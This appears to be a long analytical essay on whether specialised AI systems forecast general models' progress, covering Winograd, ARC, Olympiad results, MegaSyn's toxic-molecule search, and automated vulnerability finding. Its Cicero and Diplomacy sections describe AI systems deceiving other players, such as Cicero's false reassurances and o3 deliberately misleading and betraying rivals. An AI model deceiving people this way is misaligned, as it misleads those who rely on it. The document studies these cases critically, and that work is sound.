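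### Why a general model caught up so quickly

GPT-3 had no fine-tuning for pronoun problems and saw at most a few dozen examples in its prompt. In 2020 it scored 88.3% on the original schemas and 77.7% on WinoGrande, both within two points of the fine-tuned RoBERTa's scores. The best specialised systems then pulled ahead again on WinoGrande, where GPT-4's 2023 score of 87.5% was still below the specialised record from 2021.

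The best-supported explanation for the short gap is that the specialised and general systems both relied mainly on pretraining on large amounts of text. With similar fine-tuning on the students' problems, RoBERTa beat BERT by more than ten points, mainly because of its better pretraining. Untuned GPT-2 was already within two points of the best fine-tuned BERT. GPT-3 was several hundred times as large as RoBERTa, and its additional pretraining apparently made up for the lack of fine-tuning. The 2019 successes were therefore a reasonable basis for a forecast about general models, whereas a hand-written program's success in 2016 would not have been.

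Leaked test items are another possible explanation. GPT-3's training text included some of the original schemas. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that two large public training collections, RedPajama and the Pile, contain 58.2% and about 30% of them. If, for illustration, GPT-3 had seen 58.2% of the items and remembered every answer, it would still have needed to get 72% of the others right to reach 88.3% overall. Leakage could have raised its score considerably without accounting for all of it.

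Leakage is an even weaker explanation for WinoGrande, whose creators keep the test answers private. A later check found only about 1% of its public validation problems online, and Gevers and colleagues found that memorisation had very little effect on scores. But when they paraphrased the validation problems so that the missing word came at the end, every model did worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. They concluded that WinoGrande overestimates reasoning ability. However, they also changed which words' probabilities they compared when scoring, which may explain some of the drop.

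The remaining explanation is that the models' common sense had improved. This is compatible with the other two, since pretraining could have improved their common sense. The best early evidence comes from COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. RoBERTa scored 86.4% after fine-tuning on COPA alone and 90.6% when it was first fine-tuned on WinoGrande's pronoun problems, a different task. Sakaguchi and colleagues found this encouraging but warned that both tests might contain similar biases.

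### Whether the defeat meant anything

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the test, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and other colleagues. They judged that the test had succeeded in being easy for people and easy to mark, but had failed as an adequate test of common sense. They thought the central mistake was to assume that machines would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people use it to do so. They also pointed out that the schemas cover little of everyday knowledge. Only one involves reasoning about what somebody thinks another person believes, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. The test also didn't require explanations, which models of the time often got wrong even when they had resolved the pronoun correctly. Kocijan and colleagues thought this may have hastened the test's defeat, but that explanations would have been hard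 to mark.

Their argument about the test still holds, but it doesn't show that the models lacked common sense, because a machine that resolves pronouns by a different method may still have the relevant knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that Elazar's criticisms concerned fine-tuned systems and didn't cover the later successes of models without fine-tuning. When they wrote that AI had made little progress in common sense, they were judging models from 2022 and earlier, which often gave nonsensical answers to simple questions.

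The case that this success reflected growing common sense has become stronger since then. If the models had only learned tricks for resolving pronouns, they should have kept failing other tests of everyday reasoning, especially tests designed to catch them out. One such test, SimpleBench, has 213 six-option questions about space, time and social situations, many with misleading wording, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%. By late 2025 SimpleBench listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives September 2026 scores of 86.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro.

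The human average of 83.7% comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. That sample is too small for the models' three-point lead to show that they are better than people, but they have clearly caught up on these questions. The standard prompt's instruction to pick "the most realistic answer" does help them a little.

Other tests still show gaps in models' common sense. *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight leading models 100 brainteasers meant to be trivially easy for people. The best model scored 80.3%, and accuracy in the hardest categories averaged about 40%. The models tended to use rules of thumb that work in most situations but not in these. Tests like this select for models' weaknesses, much as WinoGrande's filter did, so they are better for finding particular failures than for measuring a model's overall common sense.

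*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) checked more directly what a Winograd score means by testing whether it predicts performance on other tasks. For 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, it compared scores on WinoGrande and three other commonsense tests with scores on eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. Models that did well on WinoGrande also tended to do well on false-belief stories, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The commonsense tests also predicted which models could spot physically implausible stories, but they were much less useful for predicting which could understand hints, indirect requests or the emotions behind a remark.

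Even the false-belief result may reflect general ability, because scores on mathematics and logic questions predicted it too. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for these scores and for the models' size and family, no correlation remained statistically significant. But they tested only 23 models, and some of their tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so they could easily have missed a real relationship. The paraphrased version of WinoGrande, which should have been harder to solve by shortcuts, predicted false-belief scores less well than the original, with a correlation of 0.35.

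## Puzzle and mathematics contests taken by both kinds of system

Less than a year after specialised systems passed 90% on the Winograd schemas, a general model came within two points of the best of them. ARC has a longer record. Engineers have entered systems in its contests since 2020, and the organisers also test general models on hidden puzzles. The original edition, ARC-AGI-1, and a harder one from 2025, ARC-AGI-2, use coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

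| Date | Edition | Contest system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (program search) | 0% (GPT-3) |
| November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% (the ARChitects) | 18% (o1-preview) |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | – | 75.7% (o3, preview version) |
| August 2025 | ARC-AGI-3, preview games | 12.6% (StochasticGoose) | – |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% (NVARC) | – |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | – | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
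| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | – | over 90% (GPT-5.6) |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.3% (Fields Model) | – |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.6% (Tufa Labs) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% with its developer's settings (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

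The two columns are not strictly comparable. Contest systems run offline on limited hardware and are tested on a hidden set of puzzles that the Foundation keeps off commercial developers' servers. General models usually run on those servers, so the Foundation tests them on a separate hidden set, which might leak. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 contest entries get one graphics processor for nine hours and no network access, while systems that use commercial models have no time limit. A gap of a few points therefore means little, but many of the gaps are much larger.

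### Searching for programs, then training on each puzzle

The winner of the 2020 contest used brute-force search, trying combinations of functions until one reproduced the example outputs (*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, 2025). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no neural network in that contest scored above 1%, and that all the entries together could have solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. Brute-force search could therefore solve almost half of the original test, so a middling score on it is weak evidence of an ability to learn new skills.

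By 2023 the record had risen only to 33%. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the worked examples, and had the model repair the most promising failures. GPT-4o scored 5% by itself and 43% inside this system. The contest's official winners, the ARChitects team, reached 53.5% with an eight-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned separately on each puzzle's examples.

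Greenblatt's 43% score came from having GPT-4o write many programs for each puzzle, so it doesn't show that the model could solve 43% of the puzzles in a single attempt. A model that writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts can still solve a puzzle, because running the programs on the examples rules out most of the wrong ones. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a similar method could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle. They concluded that a score now has to be attributed to a method and its computing budget together.

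The month after the contest closed, a general model scored higher than all of its entrants. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained this model on the public ARC training puzzles, so it had some preparation for the test. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April.

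### Very small networks

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired network with only 27 million parameters. One module plans slowly while another works quickly on the details. After each burst of computation, HRM produces a complete answer grid and a score that determines whether it stops or revises the grid. Sapient reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, and posts about the result drew millions of views.

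The Foundation tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then replaced or removed its parts one at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms a respectable 32% on ARC-AGI-1, but only 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The two-module design contributed little, since a transformer of the same size, the standard design for language models, came within about five points. Revision mattered much more. Allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

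Most of HRM's performance came from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles themselves. Sapient had trained it on examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles, but not on the answers to those 400. When the Foundation trained HRM on the evaluation puzzles' examples alone, it still scored 31%, about three-quarters of its original score. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new input and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it must have learned during training which transformation goes with that code. It can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle until somebody trains it again, whereas a general model can read the examples in its prompt.

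The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified HRM to a single network with seven million parameters. It keeps a draft answer *y* and a set of working numbers *z*, and updates them for a puzzle input *x* as follows:

*z* ← network(*x*, *y*, *z*), repeated *n* times

*y* ← network(*y*, *z*)

The network can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, improving its draft each time. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper also describes CompressARC, which has just 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes before answering. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Later work supports the Foundation's doubts about HRM's design. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched HRM and TRM with a small, plain transformer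 that also trained on the evaluation puzzles' examples.

These networks are good evidence that a machine can work out many ARC rules from a few examples without language or broad knowledge of the world. They even have some merit by Chollet's standard, which is how efficiently a system learns. But they learn only grid transformations, and their scores collapsed when the puzzles became harder, so their results don't justify calling them generally intelligent.

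Systems built for these puzzles are also a poor basis for predictions about general models. ARC Prize's staff see a similarity between the two kinds of system, because a reasoning model also revises its work as it goes. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), and its more deliberate version, Deep Think, wrote 138,000. However, HRM, one of the purpose-built systems, benefited mainly from revising during training, and extra revision at test time helped it much less. The similarity is too loose for anyone in 2025 to have used it to predict how far general models would get.

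### General models take the lead

Both kinds of system scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds in the first edition. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the previous year's contest methods scored in the low single digits when the new edition came out, and that leading language models did little better. So the ARChitects' success on ARC-AGI-1 had not transferred even to harder puzzles in the same format.

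The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and NVIDIA's team won with 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. A month later, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% inside a harness built by the company Poetiq. The harness had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the cost from 81 cents to $31 a puzzle. General models were therefore ahead on accuracy but not on cost. By July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 had passed 90% on both grid editions at a negligible cost per puzzle.

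A model that can write software and summarise legal documents may still have had as much practice at ARC as a contest entry. Gemini's use of the right colour names suggested that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles and cover most of what a hidden set might contain. The Foundation believes such training has affected scores on both grid editions, but can't tell whether developers intended it or how much it helped.

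### Games without instructions

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 partly to escape this problem. Its hidden games differ deliberately from the public ones, and players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)²

The Foundation caps the score for each level slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A model that scores 0.5% could therefore have finished some early levels slowly, rather than won one game in 200.

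In March 2026 the four leading developers' models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next generation did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game but left it at zero on another. This showed that a model could use the interface and carry out a good strategy, at least when a person had designed software suited to the game. ARC Prize also published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. The program is a small working version of Block's stored-answer machine and a good reason to ignore public scores from anyone who has studied the games.

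In July OpenAI identified a less obvious problem with the official harness, under which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used "compaction", which summarises earlier parts of a long conversation. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

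OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it used the public games. But the two settings contain no information about ARC, and ChatGPT uses them too. They therefore differ from a harness whose author has studied some of the games. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, accepted that developers could use different settings as long as they reported them and the cost.

The Foundation then ran the comparison itself on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves private reasoning and summarises long conversations. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so the improvement did not come from extra computing, unlike in Greenblatt's system.

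Across different levels of reasoning effort, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning turned off. Astra could evidently discover the rules of nearly all the games, and it did worse in the standard harness mostly because it lost its earlier thinking. Removing a constraint and testing again, as Firestone had proposed, was the right way to find this out. Safety testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, and a tester who had tried only the standard harness would have badly underestimated Astra.

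The Foundation reasonably argues for keeping the standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same conditions and a truly general system should manage with its own notes. The 62.7% score is a fair measure of how well Astra decides what to write down, but not of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but acknowledged that this was no longer true on these games. It did not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with.

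By December, the choice of harness affected models' rankings as well as their scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With their own developers' adapters, Astra scored 100% and Argon 97.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 20 points to less than three.

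### Contest winners with general models inside

In the December contests, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, a figure that EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as "purpose-built", which was certainly true of the 2020 winner but is less true now, so these results are less clearly a late success for specialised systems than they first appear.

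Tufa Labs won first with a specialised system and later with a general model. Its StochasticGoose, a small image network that learned by trial and error which actions would change the screen, won the ARC-AGI-3 preview contest in August 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. In June 2026 the team won a mid-year prize with The Duck, which uses Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, a general open model with 27 billion parameters, to play by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that hand-crafted tools made The Duck perform worse, and that the team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to look at images. The second- and third-placed entries both used Google's open Gemma 4, and the third did best with all its added components switched off.

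*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. It runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general model with 176 billion parameters. Much of the engineering went into compressing the model to fit the contest's hardware. In the games, the model tries a few actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files for later use. Frieder also trained the model further for one entry in each contest, so the system is not purely general, but most of its knowledge of grids and programming presumably came from the original Qwen model.

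Systems without a general model inside did much worse. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a program with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each, and 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with NVIDIA's 2025 winner. These are real and cheap advances over the previous year, but the scores are more than 50 points behind what GPT-5.6 had achieved by July. The contest winners' rise from 24% to 91% in a year is therefore largely a result of progress in general models, so it is not independent evidence for a forecast about those models.

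### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's problems. They earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

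AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It learned by attempting huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the proofs that Lean accepted. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, much as the ARChitects' system trained on each puzzle. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program for geometric deduction. People had to translate the problems into formal language for both systems, and some solutions took up to three days. The result supported the claim that AI systems can produce such proofs, but the translation and extra time were important help.

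A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, enough for gold, from language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. ARC Prize counted this gold among the achievements of AI reasoning systems in general. Google had trained its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, further on theorem proving and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, so like o3 on ARC, it was a general model with some preparation. OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores.

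The general models' gold came 12 months after the silver-standard result. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so a gap measured there can only be a whole number of years, and the general models may have reached 28 points well before July 2025. There was no gap for gold, because general models were the first systems of either kind to reach that standard at an Olympiad. Perfect scores followed a year after gold, but they provide another measurement of the lag only if one knows how much each company had tailored its system to the contest.

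### Predicted, caused, or merely earlier

The lags vary widely. In the following table, each level is at or close to the specialised system's score, and each contest system is dated by the month its contest closed. ARC Prize set 2 November 2026 as the deadline for that year's entries.

| Test and level | Specialised system | General model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 20% | 2020 | By December 2024 | About four years |
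| ARC-AGI-1, 53.5% | November 2024 | December 2024 | One month |
| ARC-AGI-2, 24% | November 2025 | By December 2025 | At most a month |
| ARC-AGI-2, 90% | November 2026 | By July 2026 | General model ahead by at least three months |
| ARC-AGI-3, 12.6% | August 2025 | July 2026 | About 11 months, on different games |
| ARC-AGI-3, 72.6% | November 2026 | September 2026, with the adapter | General model ahead by about two months |
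| Olympiad, 28 points | July 2024 | July 2025 | At most 12 months |

On the grid puzzles, specialised systems once led general models by years but later trailed them by months. The exact gaps depend on arbitrary details like contest dates and hardware limits. They also depend on which settings count, since Astra had not reached 72.6% by September without the adapter.

An early specialised success predicts a later general one only if general success is more likely soon after it than without it. The program search of 2020 does not meet this standard, because language models took another four years to solve ARC, and those that did worked differently. AlphaProof looks better, because general models succeeded within a year. But general models have also improved rapidly where no specialised system came first, as on SimpleBench, so their success after AlphaProof might have had little to do with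 it.

It is harder to show that specialised systems caused the general success. On the Olympiad, the best evidence against this is that OpenAI matched Google's score in the same month without having built AlphaProof. Google's extra training in theorem proving may well have drawn on its earlier work, but there was evidently more than one way to reach gold. On ARC, methods from the contests could have reached general models through data or through techniques. Contestants published hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, which may have entered later models' training sets. As for techniques, *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a harness that outside researchers built around GPT-3, before OpenAI trained it into o1. Ideas can therefore move from a harness into a model, but this one wasn't invented for ARC. By 2026 the influence ran strongly the other way, from general models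 to contest entries.

A common cause, clear feedback on answers, explains more of the record. ARC Prize's staff argued in 2025 that reasoning systems could reliably automate a task if the underlying model already had enough knowledge of the field and the task gave clear feedback on whether an answer was right. Both conditions hold for Olympiad problems and grid puzzles. A checker can confirm a formal proof, and a program can compare its output with an example grid. Developers of specialised and general systems could use this feedback at about the same time, and those working on specialised systems often finished first because they had less to build. A narrow success is therefore more useful for forecasting when it relies on feedback and training material that general models can also use, and Takeno's robot relied on neither.

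The lags also look shorter than they would for a random selection of tests, because ARC and the Olympiad are famous, with prizes, publicity and thousands of competitors. All four leading American developers reported ARC scores in 2025, which gave each of them a reason to improve. Developers might ignore a less famous test for years after a specialist system passed it. The Foundation also chooses each new edition of ARC because current systems do badly on it. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, for early 2027.

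Counting only the tests that both kinds of system have passed also makes the average lag look too short. Suppose specialists pass ten tests, and general models pass four of them within a year but haven't yet passed the other six. The average lag for those four is under a year, but it leaves out the six tests on which general models are still behind. The lag can be long. In chess, general language models were still making illegal moves 25 years after Deep Blue's victory. A more reliable record would start from a list of tests, including obscure ones, drawn up before either kind of system had passed them, and would keep counting the years for every test that general models had not yet passed.

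## Specialised systems that showed a dangerous capability

Specialised systems have also been among the first to show skills that could cause serious harm, such as proposing poisons, misleading people in negotiations and breaking into software. Governments and AI companies then have to decide what to conclude from each success about general-purpose models.

### Forty thousand molecules

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that designs possible drugs with software called MegaSyn. The company ran the experiment after a Swiss government laboratory invited it to tell a conference how people might misuse such technology. MegaSyn normally avoids molecules that it predicts to be toxic, but the researchers had it search for them instead. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules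 that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data had not contained them. Many of the new molecules had a higher predicted toxicity than VX.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins were so uneasy about the list that they didn't even narrow it down by computer. King's College London, a co-author's university, nevertheless described 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic" in its press release *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Some certainly are, since the list includes VX. But a search that keeps the molecules with the highest predicted toxicity also tends to keep those whose toxicity the program overestimates, and such programs are usually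 least reliable for molecules unlike those they were trained on.

The attribution claim therefore holds only in a narrow form. MegaSyn can propose plausible toxic molecules, and its rediscovery of weapons missing from its training data is good evidence that the proposals aren't random. Designing a usable weapon takes much more. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, said that making and safely handling such chemicals takes expertise and materials, and is harder still for new molecules whose properties nobody has studied. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that getting candidates quickly could still speed up weapons development.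 Both views may be right, since a list of candidates saves time only for people who can make and test them.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, says the danger lies in how easily the researchers redirected MegaSyn, whether or not any particular molecule is toxic. This claim is sound, but it is about drug-design software. The experiment involved no language models, and MegaSyn can't read a question or explain an answer, so its success was no reason to expect a chatbot to invent nerve agents. The result matters for chatbots mainly if they can operate software like MegaSyn.

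### Cicero and the charge of deception

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and then they all move at once. Their promises are not binding. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* explains that most earlier Diplomacy programs relied on hand-written rules and played far worse than people. A later program that learned from human games did much better, but in a version without negotiation.

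In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that negotiated in English while playing Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an online league without telling its opponents that it was a program (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. One player later said they suspected an account might be a bot, but no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

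Meta said it designed Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". A planning program predicts what all the players will do and chooses Cicero's moves. It passes the moves planned for the current turn to a language model, which writes messages to fit them. So if Cicero tells Italy where its army is going, the message should describe the real plan. To teach the language model to do this, the researchers used another program to label messages from human games with the moves they implied. They trained that program only on examples in which an automatic lie detector had classified the player as truthful. During play, further programs delete messages that are nonsensical or contradict the plan.

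Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI deception* that Cicero had deceived people anyway. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany they were ready to attack. Park's group called this premeditated. They also reported that after a breakdown took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

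Meta's description of the design helps explain how an "honest" system could do this. The planner chose Cicero's moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns, so a promise about the future didn't commit Cicero to anything. Cicero also recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a statement that was true when Cicero sent it could be false a minute later.

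Some false messages were errors. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with the plan. In another test, the filter for contradictory messages caught 65% of them and removed 24% of all messages. If these rates had held in the league, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent, or roughly four a game, would have contradicted its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that such messages occasionally got through.

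Another filter makes it harder to call Cicero honest. It estimated how the other players would react to each possible message and deleted messages that would leave Cicero worse off, such as a warning to the target of an attack. Cicero therefore withheld information by design. Because the filter could pass a false message that helped Cicero but would delete a true one that hurt it, it favoured useful falsehoods, even though no part of the system was designed to invent them.

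*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponents. This description is hard to reconcile with Cicero's design, which includes a planner that predicts every opponent's moves and a filter that the designers added on purpose.

Whether the attribution claim is true depends on what counts as deception. Cicero caused people to believe false things and benefited from it. Park's stronger charge of premeditation is true only if Cicero was already planning the attack when it reassured England. The agreement with Germany suggests that it was, but the planner didn't have to follow agreements made in the chat. The moves Cicero was planning at that moment would be much better evidence than the conversation.

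General models now play Diplomacy too, and some of them deceive more openly. In June 2025 the media company Every had several play against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, and wrote in its private notes that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also helped draw Claude Opus 4 into a coalition with the promise of a four-way draw, which the game didn't allow, and Opus was later betrayed. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* cites a study of another game, Among Us, in which some players secretly work against the rest. In that study, models trained by reinforcement learning were good at deceiving others but worse at detecting deception.

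The notes that o3 wrote are better evidence of planned deception than Cicero's messages. But Every's models were playing other models, so the games don't show that the models can negotiate with people as well as Cicero did. Diplomacy also rewards lying, so a model that lies there may not lie elsewhere. The games show what a model can do, but they are much weaker evidence of what it tends to do unprompted. Cicero is even weaker evidence of what general models tend to do, because its designers specified what its messages should be based on.

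Cicero looks fairly good as a forecast, since general models were playing the full game of Diplomacy about two and a half years later. Those models had no planner like Cicero's, but both relied on a language model trained on human writing, which contains plenty of bargaining and lying. In 2022, someone could have predicted from that training alone that general models would learn to deceive.

### From Mayhem to general models

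In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of a contest in which machines attacked and defended software without human help. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points. According to Communications of the ACM, less than 11% separated the highest and lowest scores.

Mayhem then played against 14 human teams at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and came last. According to LegitBS (2016), which ran the contest, Mayhem finished with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. At several points, Mayhem had been ahead of human teams.

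DARPA (2016) reported that its programme manager, Mike Walker, called the machine contest "clear proof of principle" that automated defence at machine speed was possible. The contest supported that claim of feasibility. Walker also considered it a first step towards fully automated defence. Dreyfus would have objected to calling it a first step, but the forecast turned out well.

The second step came nine years later, in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The systems again had to work without human help. Teams earned points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them correctly, according to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second. CyberScoop reports that the finalists' systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61%, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws, 12 in Java software and six in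 C software. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws.

Mayhem found flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs and by working out mathematically which inputs would reach a particular piece of code. The 2025 systems combined methods like these with commercial language models, which could read the code and write patches. Like recent winners of the ARC contests, they were purpose-built systems that contained general models.

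General models meanwhile needed less and less of this engineering. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that their average success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. In late 2024 Google's Big Sleep, a general model in a purpose-built harness, found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had given it standard testing tools but no custom harness or special instructions for using them. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute was reporting that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

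The lag from Mayhem was therefore about eight years if Big Sleep counts as a general model, and nine and a half if only a model without a custom harness counts. Both are far longer than the recent lags in puzzle and mathematics contests, which were a year or less. A prediction, based on Mayhem's win, that general models would soon find flaws in software would have been wrong for most of a decade. Language models eventually gained this ability because developers trained them on vast amounts of public code, then improved them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Nobody could have learned this from the 2016 contest. Mayhem's success did show that a computer could check much of the work, and automatic checking later helped developers of general models too.

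### Feedback and general training

A program can often check whether a reported software flaw is real by running the software on the input that is supposed to trigger it. It can test a patch by running that input again and checking that everything else still works. A patch can pass every test and still leave part of the problem, but these checks are quick and use so little computing power that training can include millions of them.

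A computer can predict a molecule's toxicity instantly, but measuring its actual toxicity requires laboratory work that is slow, dangerous and, for chemical weapons, generally illegal. A general model trained on these predictions might only learn to get good scores from the program that makes them.

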